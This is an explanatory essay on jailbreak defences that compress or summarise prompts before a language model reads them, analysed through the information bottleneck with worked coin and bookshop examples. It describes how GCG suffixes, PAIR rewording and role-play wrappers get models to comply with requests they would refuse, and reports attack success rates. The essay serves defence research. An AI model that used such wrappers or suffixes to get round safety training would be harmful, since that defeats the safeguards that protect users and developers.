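# Does the information bottleneck explain what a prompt compressor can safely discard before a jailbreak reaches the model?

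## Jailbreaks, prompt compressors and the measurement of information

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a request it would refuse if asked directly. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but whether a model refuses depends partly on how the user phrases the request. Some defences therefore shorten the prompt before the model answers, or extract a brief statement of what the user wants, so that the request stands out from the story or role-play around it. The information bottleneck, a principle from information theory, may explain why this should work. Under this principle, a good summary keeps what helps predict a chosen target and as little as possible of everything else.

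### Requests and wrappers

Suppose a bookshop has trained its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses. Another customer writes a page of dialogue set at a retirement dinner, where an old inspector reminisces about the case in the novel, and asks the chatbot for the inspector's closing speech. The chatbot writes the speech and names the murderer. The request is what a customer wants the model to do, however it is presented, and here both customers want it to name the murderer. The wrapper is the text placed around the request, here the dinner, the inspector and the speech.

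Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, write the same split as X = S(G, F), where the prompt X is a function of a goal G (the request) and a framing F (the wrapper). They assume for simplicity that these two factors account for everything in the prompt. In their model of a jailbreak, the language model complies when the weighted total of the task's reward and penalty passes a threshold, and the framing sets the weights. A new wrapper can therefore push the total over the threshold without changing the request, much as people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, instead propose that the wrapper draws the model's attention away from the harmful question. Under either explanation, removing the wrapper should help.

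Wrappers are broadly either strings of odd tokens or fluent text, like the retirement dinner. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) automatically searches for a suffix of odd tokens that makes the model more likely to agree. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) is an attack that automatically rewords a request in fluent text.

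A defence can work much better against one kind of jailbreak than another. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced IBProtector, a compressor trained on a bottleneck objective, and compared it with SmoothLLM, an older defence that randomly alters characters in the prompt. On the open model Vicuna-13B, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG from 82.5% to 24.2%, but that of PAIR only from 87.5% to 68.3%. The test used a single altered copy of each prompt, whereas SmoothLLM normally combines several, so these figures may understate its effectiveness. I would still expect a gap between the two attacks, because GCG relies on a string of odd tokens that tends to stop working when a few characters change, while a story like PAIR's still makes sense with a few typos.

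### Selecting words and rewriting

A prompt compressor is a program that shortens a prompt. Engineers first built prompt compressors to save money, since long prompts slow a model down and use more memory. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the compressors that output ordinary words into those that filter, which keep some of the original words and delete the rest, and those that paraphrase. *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper on handling long texts, makes the same distinction. Other compressors turn the prompt into lists of numbers that only a model can read, and they are not covered here.

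The survey illustrates filtering and paraphrasing with a short passage about the solar system, followed by the question of which planet is the largest. Filtering leaves fragments such as "solar system, Earth third closest planet Sun", while paraphrasing leaves two short, grammatical sentences. Both versions keep the facts about Earth's position and its water, although the question needs only the fact about Jupiter. A compressor given this as the only question to be answered from the passage could have dropped the facts about Earth.

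Selective Context and LLMLingua, two well-known filters, delete the words with the lowest self-information. If a language model gives a word probability p in its context, the word's self-information is log₂(1/p). A word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 carries 10. This rule is sensible for saving money but awkward for defending against jailbreaks. Hardly anything is less predictable than a string of odd tokens, so a filter of this kind would tend to keep a GCG suffix and trim the plain English of the request. A defence needs a measure of relevance, and self-information doesn't provide one because a surprising word can be irrelevant.

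A rewriter produces new text, so it may introduce something that was never in the prompt. A filter avoids this because it can only output words that the user wrote, though deleting a "not" can still reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### What happens to the discarded words

Defences put the shortened text to three different uses, and "discard" means something different in each.

IBProtector replaces the prompt with a compressed version, which is all the target model reads. The model cannot recover a discarded word, even one that mattered, whether the user is an attacker or a student with an innocent question.

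*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) produces an intention summary, a short statement of what the user is asking for. It places this summary in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's text. The compressor discards words only from the summary and leaves the user's prompt intact, so the wrapper still reaches the model in full. The summary can only change how the model treats the wrapper.

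Intention Analysis, the method of Zhang and colleagues, has no separate compressor. The model first states the essential intention of the prompt, then answers with both the prompt and that statement in its input. Since the whole prompt remains, "discarding" the wrapper can only mean that the model gives it less weight, and the model that states the intention is the same one the wrapper targets. Zhang and colleagues report that the method cut the average success rate of five attacks on Vicuna-7B from 79.0% to 2.9%. PAIR was not among the five. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested the method against PAIR, and the results varied widely by model. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 32% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99% to 89% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The stated intentions often missed the hidden harm, so the method evidently depends on how well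 the model interprets the prompt. When they trained the models on worked examples of stating an intention before answering, PAIR's success rate fell to 19% and 22%.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

To work out what a compressor can safely drop, we need to measure how much one thing reveals about another. Information theory provides four quantities for this, and coin examples can show how each works.

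Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Entropy is the average self-information of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-headed coin has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains entropy by counting the sequences a source is likely to produce. If each flip has entropy H, a long record of N flips will almost certainly be one of roughly 2^(N·H) typical sequences, so 1,000 flips of the biased coin fit into about 470 bits.

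Mutual information, I(A;B), is how many bits knowing A removes, on average, from the uncertainty about B:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A),

where H(B|A) is the entropy that remains in B once A is known. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin and reports the result over a bad telephone line, which turns heads into tails, or tails into heads, one time in ten. Before the call, the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. After it, the listener is 90% sure, which leaves 0.47 bits. The report is therefore worth 0.53 bits. The quantity is symmetric, so the flip reveals as much about the report as the report does about the flip.

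Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is how many bits A still tells about B once C is known:

I(A;B|C) = H(B|C) − H(B|A,C).

Conditional mutual information is never negative, and *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once C is known. It can be smaller or larger than the plain mutual information. If C is a copy of the telephone report A, then A adds nothing and the 0.53 bits fall to 0. If instead A and C are two fair coin flips and B records whether they match, A alone reveals nothing about B, because the chance of a match is one half whichever way A lands. Once C is known, A determines B, so I(A;B|C) is one full bit. Someone who scored the coins separately would therefore discard both, even though together they determine B.

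The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, a true one P and a predicted one Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

If a coin is fair but someone believes it lands heads nine times in ten, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.74 bits per flip. Over twenty flips that come to ten heads and ten tails, this adds up to nearly 15 bits, so the record is about 27,000 times more likely if the coin is fair than if the belief is right. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten and someone believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits per flip. Mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of A and B and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated. A designer of prompt compressors can use the divergence to compare the replies a model is likely to give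 to the full prompt with those it is likely to give to the shortened one.

One theorem about these quantities limits every compressor. Let X be the prompt, let Y be the target variable (the thing a summary should help to predict, such as a harm label or the right response), and let Z be any text that a compressor computes from X alone, with or without random choices. The data-processing inequality states that

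I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing a prompt cannot add information about the target. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the simplest case, in which Z is a fixed function of X, among the basic properties of mutual information. In the telephone example, if the listener passes the report on over a second, equally bad line, the final report is wrong 18% of the time and the information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

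This makes the success of such defences slightly puzzling. A shortened prompt can't hold more evidence about the right response than the full prompt does. If a summary Z is computed from the prompt X alone, placing it beside X adds no information about the right response Y, because I(Z;Y|X) = 0. Training may have made the compressor very good at reading jailbreaks, but the inequality already allows for unlimited skill, since it bounds what an ideal reader could extract. A language model that falls for a jailbreak is not an ideal reader, so any gain has to come from making the evidence easier for that particular model to use.

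### Attack success and benign answers

Researchers judge these defences mainly by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that the judge in a given study counts as successful. The benign answering rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Either is easy to perfect at the expense of the other. Blanking every prompt, for example, stops all jailbreaks but leaves every harmless prompt unanswered. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Self Defense, which has a second model check the output for harm, cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 87.5% to 44.2%, but it also cut the benign answering rate from 97.8% to 79.6%.

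Both rates are cruder than they look. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Yeo and colleagues object that a reply without such a phrase need not be harmful, so they have another model score each reply from 1 to 10 and count only a 10 as a success. Phrase matching can also overcount refusals, which matters particularly for compressors, because a model that apologises when the shortened prompt makes no sense is counted the same as one that recognised a harmful request.

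Figures from different studies are also hard to compare, so the useful comparisons are mostly those within a single study. With no defence, Liu and colleagues recorded a 67.5% success rate for PAIR against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Li, Ahn and colleagues recorded 0% for the same attack on the same model, but they used different attack prompts and a different scoring toolkit.

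The benign answering rate is also an incomplete measure, because a model can answer and be wrong. In the SecurityLingua tests, GPT-4 with SmoothLLM refused only 4.1% of ordinary benchmark questions, yet its average score dropped from 69.7 to 58.0. Liu and colleagues measured their rate on 230 trivia questions, which have little or no surrounding context to lose. A high rate on these questions is reassuring about trivia, but it is much weaker evidence about a novelist or a nurse whose harmless request makes sense only in context.

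Those users are why "safely" needs an exact definition. In the bookshop example, cutting the dinner and the inspector changes the chatbot's actual response from a speech to a refusal, as intended, but the right response was a refusal all along. A compressor can safely discard words if removing them doesn't change the right response, and it has to find those words without being told what the right response is. Does the information bottleneck predict which words they are?

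## What the information bottleneck says can be dropped

The information bottleneck can predict which words to drop only after someone has chosen a target variable Y and worked out how prompts relate to it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced the principle to fix a weakness in the standard theory of lossy compression. That theory requires a score for how bad each possible error is, and writing that score means deciding which features of the signal matter. Nobody knows how to write one for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced the score with a second variable, Y. If Y is the transcript, the relevant features of the sound are those that help predict the words, while other features become relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

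### The objective and its trade-off

A summary S of a prompt X comes from a rule p(s|x), which gives the probability of producing summary s from prompt x. The rule may involve chance, but it can depend only on the prompt. The best rule minimises

I(X;S) − βI(S;Y).

I(X;S) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the prompt, useful or not. It ranges from zero for a blank summary to H(X) for a full copy. I(S;Y) is the number of bits the summary gives about the target, which cannot exceed I(X;Y) by the data-processing inequality. β sets the trade-off between the two. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) describes this as giving up 1/β bits of prediction for every bit saved on the summary. At β = 0 only brevity counts, so the best summary is blank, and as β grows, prediction takes priority.

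In the telephone example, let X be the report that arrives over the bad line and Y the coin flip. Passing the report on exactly keeps 1 bit about the report and 0.53 bits about the flip. Passing it on over a second bad line keeps 0.53 bits about the report and 0.32 about the flip. The first 0.53 bits about the report thus provide 0.32 bits about the flip, or 0.60 per bit, while the remaining 0.47 add only 0.21, or 0.45 per bit. No summary that keeps as much information about the report as either of these predicts the flip better. The highest possible I(S;Y) at each value of I(X;S) forms a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Its slope at the chosen point is 1/β, so a β of about 1.8 selects the second bad line. Below about 1.56, the best summary is blank, because even the first bits about the report provide too little information about the flip to be worth keeping.

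A summary S is sufficient if it predicts the target Y as well as the full prompt X does, so that I(S;Y) = I(X;Y). A full copy of the prompt is always sufficient, which is why statisticians also ask for minimality. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) defines the minimal sufficient summary as the one with the smallest I(X;S), and presents the bottleneck objective as a relaxation of that older idea. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the minimal summary can be computed from any other sufficient summary. Removing anything more from it would therefore lose information about the target. According to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), the link between the objective and minimal sufficiency holds in only one direction for continuous inputs, but this limit does not affect prompts because they are strings of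 discrete tokens.

Shalizi and Crutchfield explain that the minimal sufficient summary groups two prompts together exactly when they have the same p(y|x), meaning that each possible response is as likely to be right for one prompt as for the other. The bottleneck approaches this grouping as β goes to infinity.

Exact equality is a harsh standard. If refusal is right with probability 97% for one prompt and 97.1% for another, a sufficient summary has to keep them apart. A finite β lets them merge. Tishby and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfies

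p(s|x) = p(s) · 2^(−βD) / Z, with D = D(p(y|x)‖p(y|s)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the right responses to this prompt and the right responses to the group as a whole. Take a prompt that the model should certainly refuse, and two equally common groups. In one, refusal is right 99% of the time, and in the other, half the time. The divergences are 0.0145 bits and 1 bit, so at β = 10 the prompt is about 930 times likelier to join the first group. The formula is circular, because p(y|s) depends on which prompts are in the group. Tishby and colleagues solve it by adjusting the groups and their averages in turn, a procedure that settles down but may settle on different answers from different starting points.

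The formula also requires p(y|x) for every prompt. Tishby and colleagues assume the joint distribution of X and Y is known, but for jailbreaks, obtaining p(y|x) is most of the difficulty. A developer who already knew the right response to every prompt would hardly need a compressor. The principle defines what a good compressor would discard, but the developer still has to estimate p(y|x) from labelled examples.

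### When the wrapper can go

Suppose, as Farzam and colleagues do, that a prompt consists of a request R and a wrapper W and nothing else. The information in the prompt then splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(Y;W|R).

A summary that keeps only the request captures I(R;Y) bits of information about the right response and loses the other I(Y;W|R) bits in the full prompt. A compressor that keeps the request can drop the wrapper without loss exactly when I(Y;W|R) = 0. This means that, for any given request, the probabilities of the right responses are the same in every wrapper the request comes in.

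In the bookshop, for example, half the customers ask whether the novel is in stock, which is benign, and half ask who the murderer is, which counts as harmful there. In each group, half ask plainly and half put the request in a story. The prompt X is therefore one of four equally likely prompts and carries 2 bits. The right response Y is to answer the stock question and refuse the other, so Y has two equally likely values and carries 1 bit.

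| Summary S | I(X;S) | I(S;Y) | I(X;S) − βI(S;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Request only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Wrapper only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The request alone predicts the response as well as the full prompt does and holds 1 bit less about X, so the wrapper can be dropped whatever β is. For any β above 1, the request alone is also better than every other summary, including those not in the table, because no summary can hold more bits about Y than about X.

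A compressor can drop the wrapper even when it isn't independent of the request. Suppose instead that nine in ten harmful requests come in a story, but only one in ten benign requests do. A story is now evidence of harm, and the wrapper carries 0.53 bits of information about the right response. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) defines a nuisance as something that affects the input but is independent of the target, so this wrapper no longer qualifies. But I(Y;W|R) is still 0, because the request alone determines the right response.

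That conclusion depends on the compressor reading the request correctly. If it misidentifies one request in ten, regardless of wrapper, the wrapper still holds 0.21 bits of information that the compressor's reading lacks. Real compressors guess at what the customer wants, so a suspicious story is still useful.

A very small I(Y;W|R) is less reassuring than zero, because it is an average over prompts. Suppose a particular wrapper reverses the right response to a request, and one in 1,000 prompts making that request uses it. For that request, the wrapper provides only 0.011 bits of information about the right response. That is easy to round down to zero, even though the wrapper changes the right response every time it appears. The rule fails more thoroughly when harm depends on the request and wrapper together, as with the two coins that had to match.

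Minimising the objective can also discard a wrapper that affects the right response. Keeping the whole wrapper raises the objective by H(W|R) bits and lowers it by β · I(Y;W|R). If a story takes 300 bits to specify and adds 0.01 bits about the right response, keeping all of it lowers the objective only if β exceeds 30,000. A better summary might keep just the relevant detail, but at a low β the optimal summary may drop even that. An optimal summary is therefore safe for a defence to use only if it is also sufficient.

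### Grouping prompts and deleting words

The information bottleneck sorts prompts into groups, and each group can have any label. If Y is only a harm label, the digits 0 and 1 are a perfect summary, but a chatbot that received only a 0 couldn't identify which book the customer wanted. This problem comes from the choice of Y. A filter has a further problem because it can't output arbitrary labels, only words from the prompt in their original order.

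"Who did it?" and "Name the murderer" have the same right response, so they belong in the same group. But they have no words in common, so a filter cannot reduce them to the same text without deleting everything. If the two are equally likely, the filter has to keep 1 bit about the phrasing that the bottleneck would drop. The retirement dinner is harder still, because that customer asked for the inspector's closing speech and may never have used the word "murderer". A filter can produce a plain statement of the request only if the words for it are already there, whereas a rewriter can supply them.

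Mutual information also does not measure length. Liu and colleagues point out that penalising I(X;S) can favour stop words such as "the" and "of", which carry few bits and so add little to the penalty. A summary can score well on the penalty and still be mostly filler.

It is hard to say how much compressors lose by only deleting tokens. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, define a compressor as any rule, possibly random, that turns a prompt into a shorter sequence of tokens. They judge it by the average fraction of the length it keeps and by how far the target model's answers stray from the correct ones. On artificial binary prompts, they could compute the best possible trade-off, and most existing methods, which select tokens, fell far short of it. Deletion cannot be the whole reason, because their own method, Adaptive QuerySelect, also selects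 tokens, but it takes the user's question into account and varies how much it keeps. It outperformed the best possible compressor that doesn't have the question, so in that test knowing the question helped more than being free to rewrite the prompt.

*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) presents BabelTele, in which language models write and read compact strings that people cannot understand. These strings are closer to the bottleneck's arbitrary labels than an ordinary rewrite is. The drawback for a defence is that no one could read them to check what the compressor had thrown away.

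### When the prompt settles the target

In the bookshop table, the best summary was the same for every β above 1. This happens whenever Y is a function of X, meaning each prompt has exactly one correct target value. Harm labels nearly meet this condition, because annotators usually settle on one label for each prompt and a training set seldom contains the same prompt twice.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the trade-off curve then consists of two straight segments. It rises with slope 1 until I(X;S) reaches H(Y), and is flat after that. The curve cannot rise above these segments because a summary cannot hold more bits about Y than about X, or more than H(Y) bits about Y. A simple compressor reaches the sloping segment by outputting the correct label with probability α and a blank otherwise. In the bookshop,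 it keeps α bits about the prompt and α bits about the response, so raising α from 0 to 1 covers the whole slope.

Since β picks out a point by its slope, it has almost nothing to pick from. Any β above 1 gives the corner where the line turns flat, any β below 1 gives a blank, and at exactly 1 every point on the slope ties. A developer who lowers β in the hope of slightly stronger compression sees no change at first and then loses everything. Kolchinsky and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network on images of handwritten digits. Across many values of β they recovered only three kinds of solution: no compression, the corner, and a blank. The jump to a blank came at a β of about 2.2 instead of 1, which they put down to practical details of the training. (They attach their multiplier to the other term, so their own figure is the inverse, 0.45.)

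Their remedy is to square the compression term and maximise

I(S;Y) − γI(X;S)²,

where γ is a new multiplier. On the sloping part, a summary that keeps r bits scores r − γr², which peaks at r = 1/(2γ). In the bookshop, γ = 1 gives half a bit and γ = 0.5 gives the full bit, so varying γ now traces the curve. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues later showed that squaring is one of a family of changes that work. Where the shape of the curve is known, they also give the multiplier for any desired level of compression, which saves the developer a search.

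The straight line is less of a problem than it sounds for a defence meant to discard only what is safe. Such a defence needs the most compressed summary that loses nothing about Y. That summary is at the corner, and Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the original objective finds it reliably. The problem arises when a developer wants a shorter summary. A compressor could keep half a bit about the bookshop response by passing on the correct label half the time and a blank otherwise. That compressor is optimal at its level of compression, and squaring the term does not rule it out. In the digit experiment, one run with the squared term put the 1s in one group, the 7s in another and the other eight digits in a third, but other runs at the same setting grouped them differently.

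A few inconsistent labels do not restore the bend. Kolchinsky and colleagues bound how far the best summary can move from the corner when the target is almost a function of the prompt. At β = 2, their bound is 0.07 bits for a yes-or-no label that breaks the pattern in one prompt in 2,000. If the label breaks the pattern in one prompt in 200, the bound rises to half a bit, out of at most 1. It is therefore too loose to show whether the best summary stays near the corner when the data is noisily labelled.

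### Bounds in place of mutual information

The examples so far have had two or four possible prompts. Calculating I(X;S) requires p(s), the overall probability of each summary, which is found by summing over every prompt that could have produced it. The probabilities p(y|s) involve the same sum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody knows how probable each one is. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that exact calculation is practical mainly for discrete variables, as in clustering words, and for variables that follow a joint bell curve. Text is discrete, but it has too many possible values for exact calculation to be practical.

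Alemi and colleagues replace the two unknown distributions with stand-ins that a computer can evaluate. The results are called variational bounds. One stand-in, q(y|s), is a trained predictor that guesses the target from the summary:

I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of log₂(1/q(y|s)).

The other, r(s), is a fixed guess about how common each summary is:

I(X;S) ≤ average of D(p(s|x)‖r(s)).

Both bounds hold because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative. In the bookshop example, if the summary is the request itself, the true value of each quantity is 1 bit. A predictor that gives the right response a probability of 90% puts the lower bound at 0.85 bits. If r(s) gives harmful requests a probability of 10% when half of all requests are harmful, the upper bound is 1.74 bits. The bounds get tighter as these stand-ins get more accurate. Training on the bounds therefore raises a guaranteed minimum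 for how well the summary does, but the summary with the highest minimum may not be the one that does best.

Alemi and colleagues trained a network this way on handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The method also made networks more robust to images altered to fool them. The best results came when the upper bound on I(X;S) was between 10 and 100 bits, though naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Some of the difference may be because the bound overestimates I(X;S), but a trained bottleneck can evidently work well while keeping much more information than the task requires.

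For text, a language model can serve as r(s). Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) do this in *Reasoning as Compression* to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They penalise each token by its self-information under a fixed language model, so a more surprising token must improve the answer's accuracy more to be worth including. On one small model, this cut the reasoning by about 24% and raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. They also prove that penalising length is equivalent to assuming that all tokens are equally likely, which gives every token a penalty of 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000.

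A penalty like the one Massoli and colleagues use would penalize a GCG suffix more than almost any other part of a prompt, so a compressor would drop the suffix unless it helped predict the target. Selective Context and LLMLingua would tend to keep it. A fluent story has a small penalty per word, so the penalty alone gives less reason to drop it. IBProtector also uses bounds, adapted to masks.

Massoli and colleagues note that the objective assumes Y is predicted from the summary alone, which isn't true when a language model can still read the prompt. Their version rewards a summary only for what it adds beyond the prompt. The ordinary discard rule still fits compressors that replace the prompt.

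There is also a limit to how much mutual information a developer can verify. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a large value from a modest sample without assumptions about the distribution. With a million examples, a developer can certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take some 90 trillion examples. This matters a good deal when Y is a whole response, but hardly at all when Y is a harm label, which holds at most 1 bit. The developer can still compare two summaries by how well a predictor does with each, because H(Y) is the same for both.

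The discard rule requires an upper bound showing that I(Y;W|R) is close to zero. The wrapper cannot add more information about the label than the uncertainty that remains once the request is known, and that uncertainty is at most the average of log₂(1/q(y|r)) for any predictor q that uses only the request. If such a predictor always gives the right label a probability of 99.9%, the wrapper adds at most 0.0014 bits on average over prompts like those in the test. If the predictor does badly, the developer cannot tell from its score whether the wrapper matters or the predictor is weak.

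## How the choice of target changes what counts as wrapper

The compressor can drop the wrapper W without loss when I(Y;W|R) is zero. Whether it is zero depends on the target Y, and the bottleneck objective does not favour any particular Y. If a developer changes the target, a sentence that was filler can become one the compressor has to keep.

### One prompt, five targets

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot to play the captain of an ocean liner crossing to New York in thick fog. In the scene, a passenger who can no longer read small print wants the detective novel for the voyage, and the captain should tell her whether the shop has it. The request is harmless, since it only asks whether the novel is in stock, and the rest of the prompt is wrapper. The table compares this prompt with the retirement dinner prompt, in which the customer wants the murderer's name.

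| Target Y | What can go from the captain prompt | What can go from the retirement dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Harm label | Everything, once the summary records "harmless" | Everything, once the summary records "harmful" |
| Attack label | Everything, once the summary records "no attack" | Everything, once the summary records "attack" |
| Underlying request | The captain, the voyage and the passenger | The dinner, the inspector and the speech |
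| Right response | The fog and New York | Everything, once the summary records that refusal is right |
| Answer the user wants | The fog and New York | Only details that would not change the speech |

If the target is a harm label, the compressor can discard even the request. A chatbot would then have nothing to answer, but the result may suit a separate classifier that only decides whether to let the prompt through. The Token Company's *Introducing Bear-2-Safety* describes a compressor for such classifiers that works by deleting words. The company reports that cutting conversational filler can make the classifiers more accurate, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

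If Y is the underlying request, a compressor can always discard the wrapper. Someone who knows the request has nothing left to predict, so I(Y;W|R) is zero by definition. An intention summary uses this target. But the zero doesn't measure harm or whether the chatbot will reply well. In the captain prompt, a good reply is in the captain's voice and mentions the large-print edition, so the passenger's eyesight matters to the response even though it isn't part of the request.

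The right response to the captain prompt is also the answer the user wants. The two differ in the retirement dinner prompt, where the customer wants a speech but the right response is a refusal. A compressor trained to preserve the answer the user wants would keep the inspector, the occasion and anything else that shaped the speech, which would help the customer get that speech.

The attack label records whether the prompt is an attempted jailbreak. A plain question about the murderer is harmful in the bookshop, but it isn't an attack. Of the four equally likely prompts in the bookshop table, only the murderer question in a story counts as one. Once the request is known, the wrapper adds half a bit of information about this label, whereas it added none when Y was the right response. If only customers who want the murderer's name used stories, the wrapper alone would determine the label and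 the compressor could drop the request.

Some defences come close to this. A perplexity filter rejects a prompt when its text is unusually hard to predict, whatever the prompt asks for. SecurityLingua, by Li and colleagues, reports that such a filter cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47% to 0%, but PAIR's on GPT-4 only from 34% to 30%. With the filter in place, GPT-4 also refused 18.6% of a set of school maths problems, which are harmless but presumably hard to predict.

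### Why refusals take fewer bits

When Y is the right response, harmful prompts can shrink much further than harmless ones, because refusals are much alike. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) detects refusals with a list of fewer than thirty stock phrases, and Li and colleagues looked for words like "sorry" or "cannot" when they built their training data.

Suppose half of all prompts are harmful and the same refusal is right for all of them. The other half consists of 1,024 equally common harmless questions, each with its own answer. A minimal sufficient summary then holds log₂(2) = 1 bit for a harmful prompt and log₂(2,048) = 11 bits for a harmless one, because it needs to identify which harmless question the customer asked, but not which harmful one.

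Real refusals vary. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, print one from Llama-3.1-8B that is a single stock line and one from Mistral-7B that tells the user where to get help in a crisis. If the right response to a worried user includes that advice, the summary has to keep the information that the user is worried.

A compressor can use this asymmetry only if it can shorten some prompts more than others, instead of deleting the same share of each. Nagle and colleagues show that, at a given average length, a compressor that knows the question never does worse by varying how much it keeps, since it can keep fewer words for easy questions and more for hard ones.

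The compressor also has to classify a prompt as harmful before shortening it to one bit. If it misclassifies a harmless question, it loses the 10 bits that identified the question. A filter also has no way to tell the model to refuse. Liu and colleagues intend IBProtector, whose target is the expected response, to keep the words in a harmful prompt that look unsafe, so that the model can detect them and refuse. The resulting summary holds far more than one bit because the model was trained on sentences, not on the bottleneck's labels.

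### When the wrapper is evidence

Now let Y be the harm label, and return to the case in which nine in ten harmful requests come in a story but only one in ten harmless requests do. The two kinds of request are equally common, so the presence or absence of a story predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Suppose the compressor's reading of the request, R̂, is right only 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the wrapper.

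With the reading alone, the compressor is 80% sure of the label, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The wrapper splits the prompts into two cases:

- **The wrapper and the reading agree** in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of prompts. They are both right in 72 of every 74, so the label is 97% certain and 0.18 bits remain.
- **They disagree** in the other 26%. The wrapper is right in 18 of every 26, or 69%, and 0.89 bits remain.

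The wrapper's contribution is the drop in uncertainty:

H(Y|R̂) = 0.72

H(Y|R̂,W) = 0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.89 = 0.36

I(Y;W|R̂) = 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits.

Recording whether the prompt came in a story, in addition to the reading, takes 0.83 more bits. Keeping both is therefore better than keeping only the reading when β is above about 2.3. If the reading is always right, both entropies are zero and the wrapper adds nothing. If it is right 99% of the time, the wrapper adds only about 0.02 bits.

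When the wrapper and the compressor's reading of the question disagree, the wrapper is more reliable, so the best yes-or-no guess always follows the wrapper. The reading changes only how confident the guess is. As a result, a novelist who puts a harmless question in a story looks 69% likely to be asking for something harmful, even when the compressor has read the question correctly.

Assuming that the compressor's errors are unrelated to the wrapper is also optimistic, since a jailbreak's story is meant to mislead. Suppose the compressor reads every plain prompt correctly and misreads 40% of stories, so that its overall error rate is still 20%. The wrapper then adds 0.44 bits, more than before, because it now also indicates when the compressor's reading is less reliable.

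### What general-purpose compressors preserve

General-purpose compressors have targets unrelated to harm. In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) aimed to preserve the text itself. They asked GPT-4 to shorten meeting transcripts by deleting words, while keeping enough for it to reconstruct the original. They labelled each original word "preserve" or "discard" and trained a small model to predict the labels. To compress a new prompt, the model scores every word and keeps the highest-scoring share.

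In bottleneck terms, the target here is the prompt, so Y = X and the objective becomes

I(X;S) − βI(S;X) = (1 − β)I(X;S).

For any β above 1, the best summary keeps all the information. It can drop only redundant words, which a reader could fill in from the rest, and a story has no more of these than a request does. The method works well for its intended purpose. On questions about the meetings, GPT-3.5's answers exactly matched the correct ones 86.9% of the time with about a third of the tokens, compared with 87.8% with the full transcript. With Selective Context, which kept more tokens, the figure was 66.3%.

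SecurityLingua uses the same kind of word classifier and the same training loss as LLMLingua-2, but its labels mark the user's intention. Li and colleagues show how both compressors score a well-known role-play jailbreak. SecurityLingua gives its highest scores to the request, while LLMLingua-2 favors the story around it. This is only one example, but because the designs are so similar, the labels probably explain the difference.

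Other compressors aim at the answer to a question. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *QUITO-X*, start from a bottleneck objective in which the question Q is given:

I(S;X|Q) − βI(S;Y|Q).

X is the background text and Y the correct answer. The method fixes the length of the summary in advance, so it can drop the first term and simply maximise I(S;Y|Q). This can't be calculated either, because nobody knows the answer in advance, so the method instead uses how much attention a small language model gives each word as it begins its answer.

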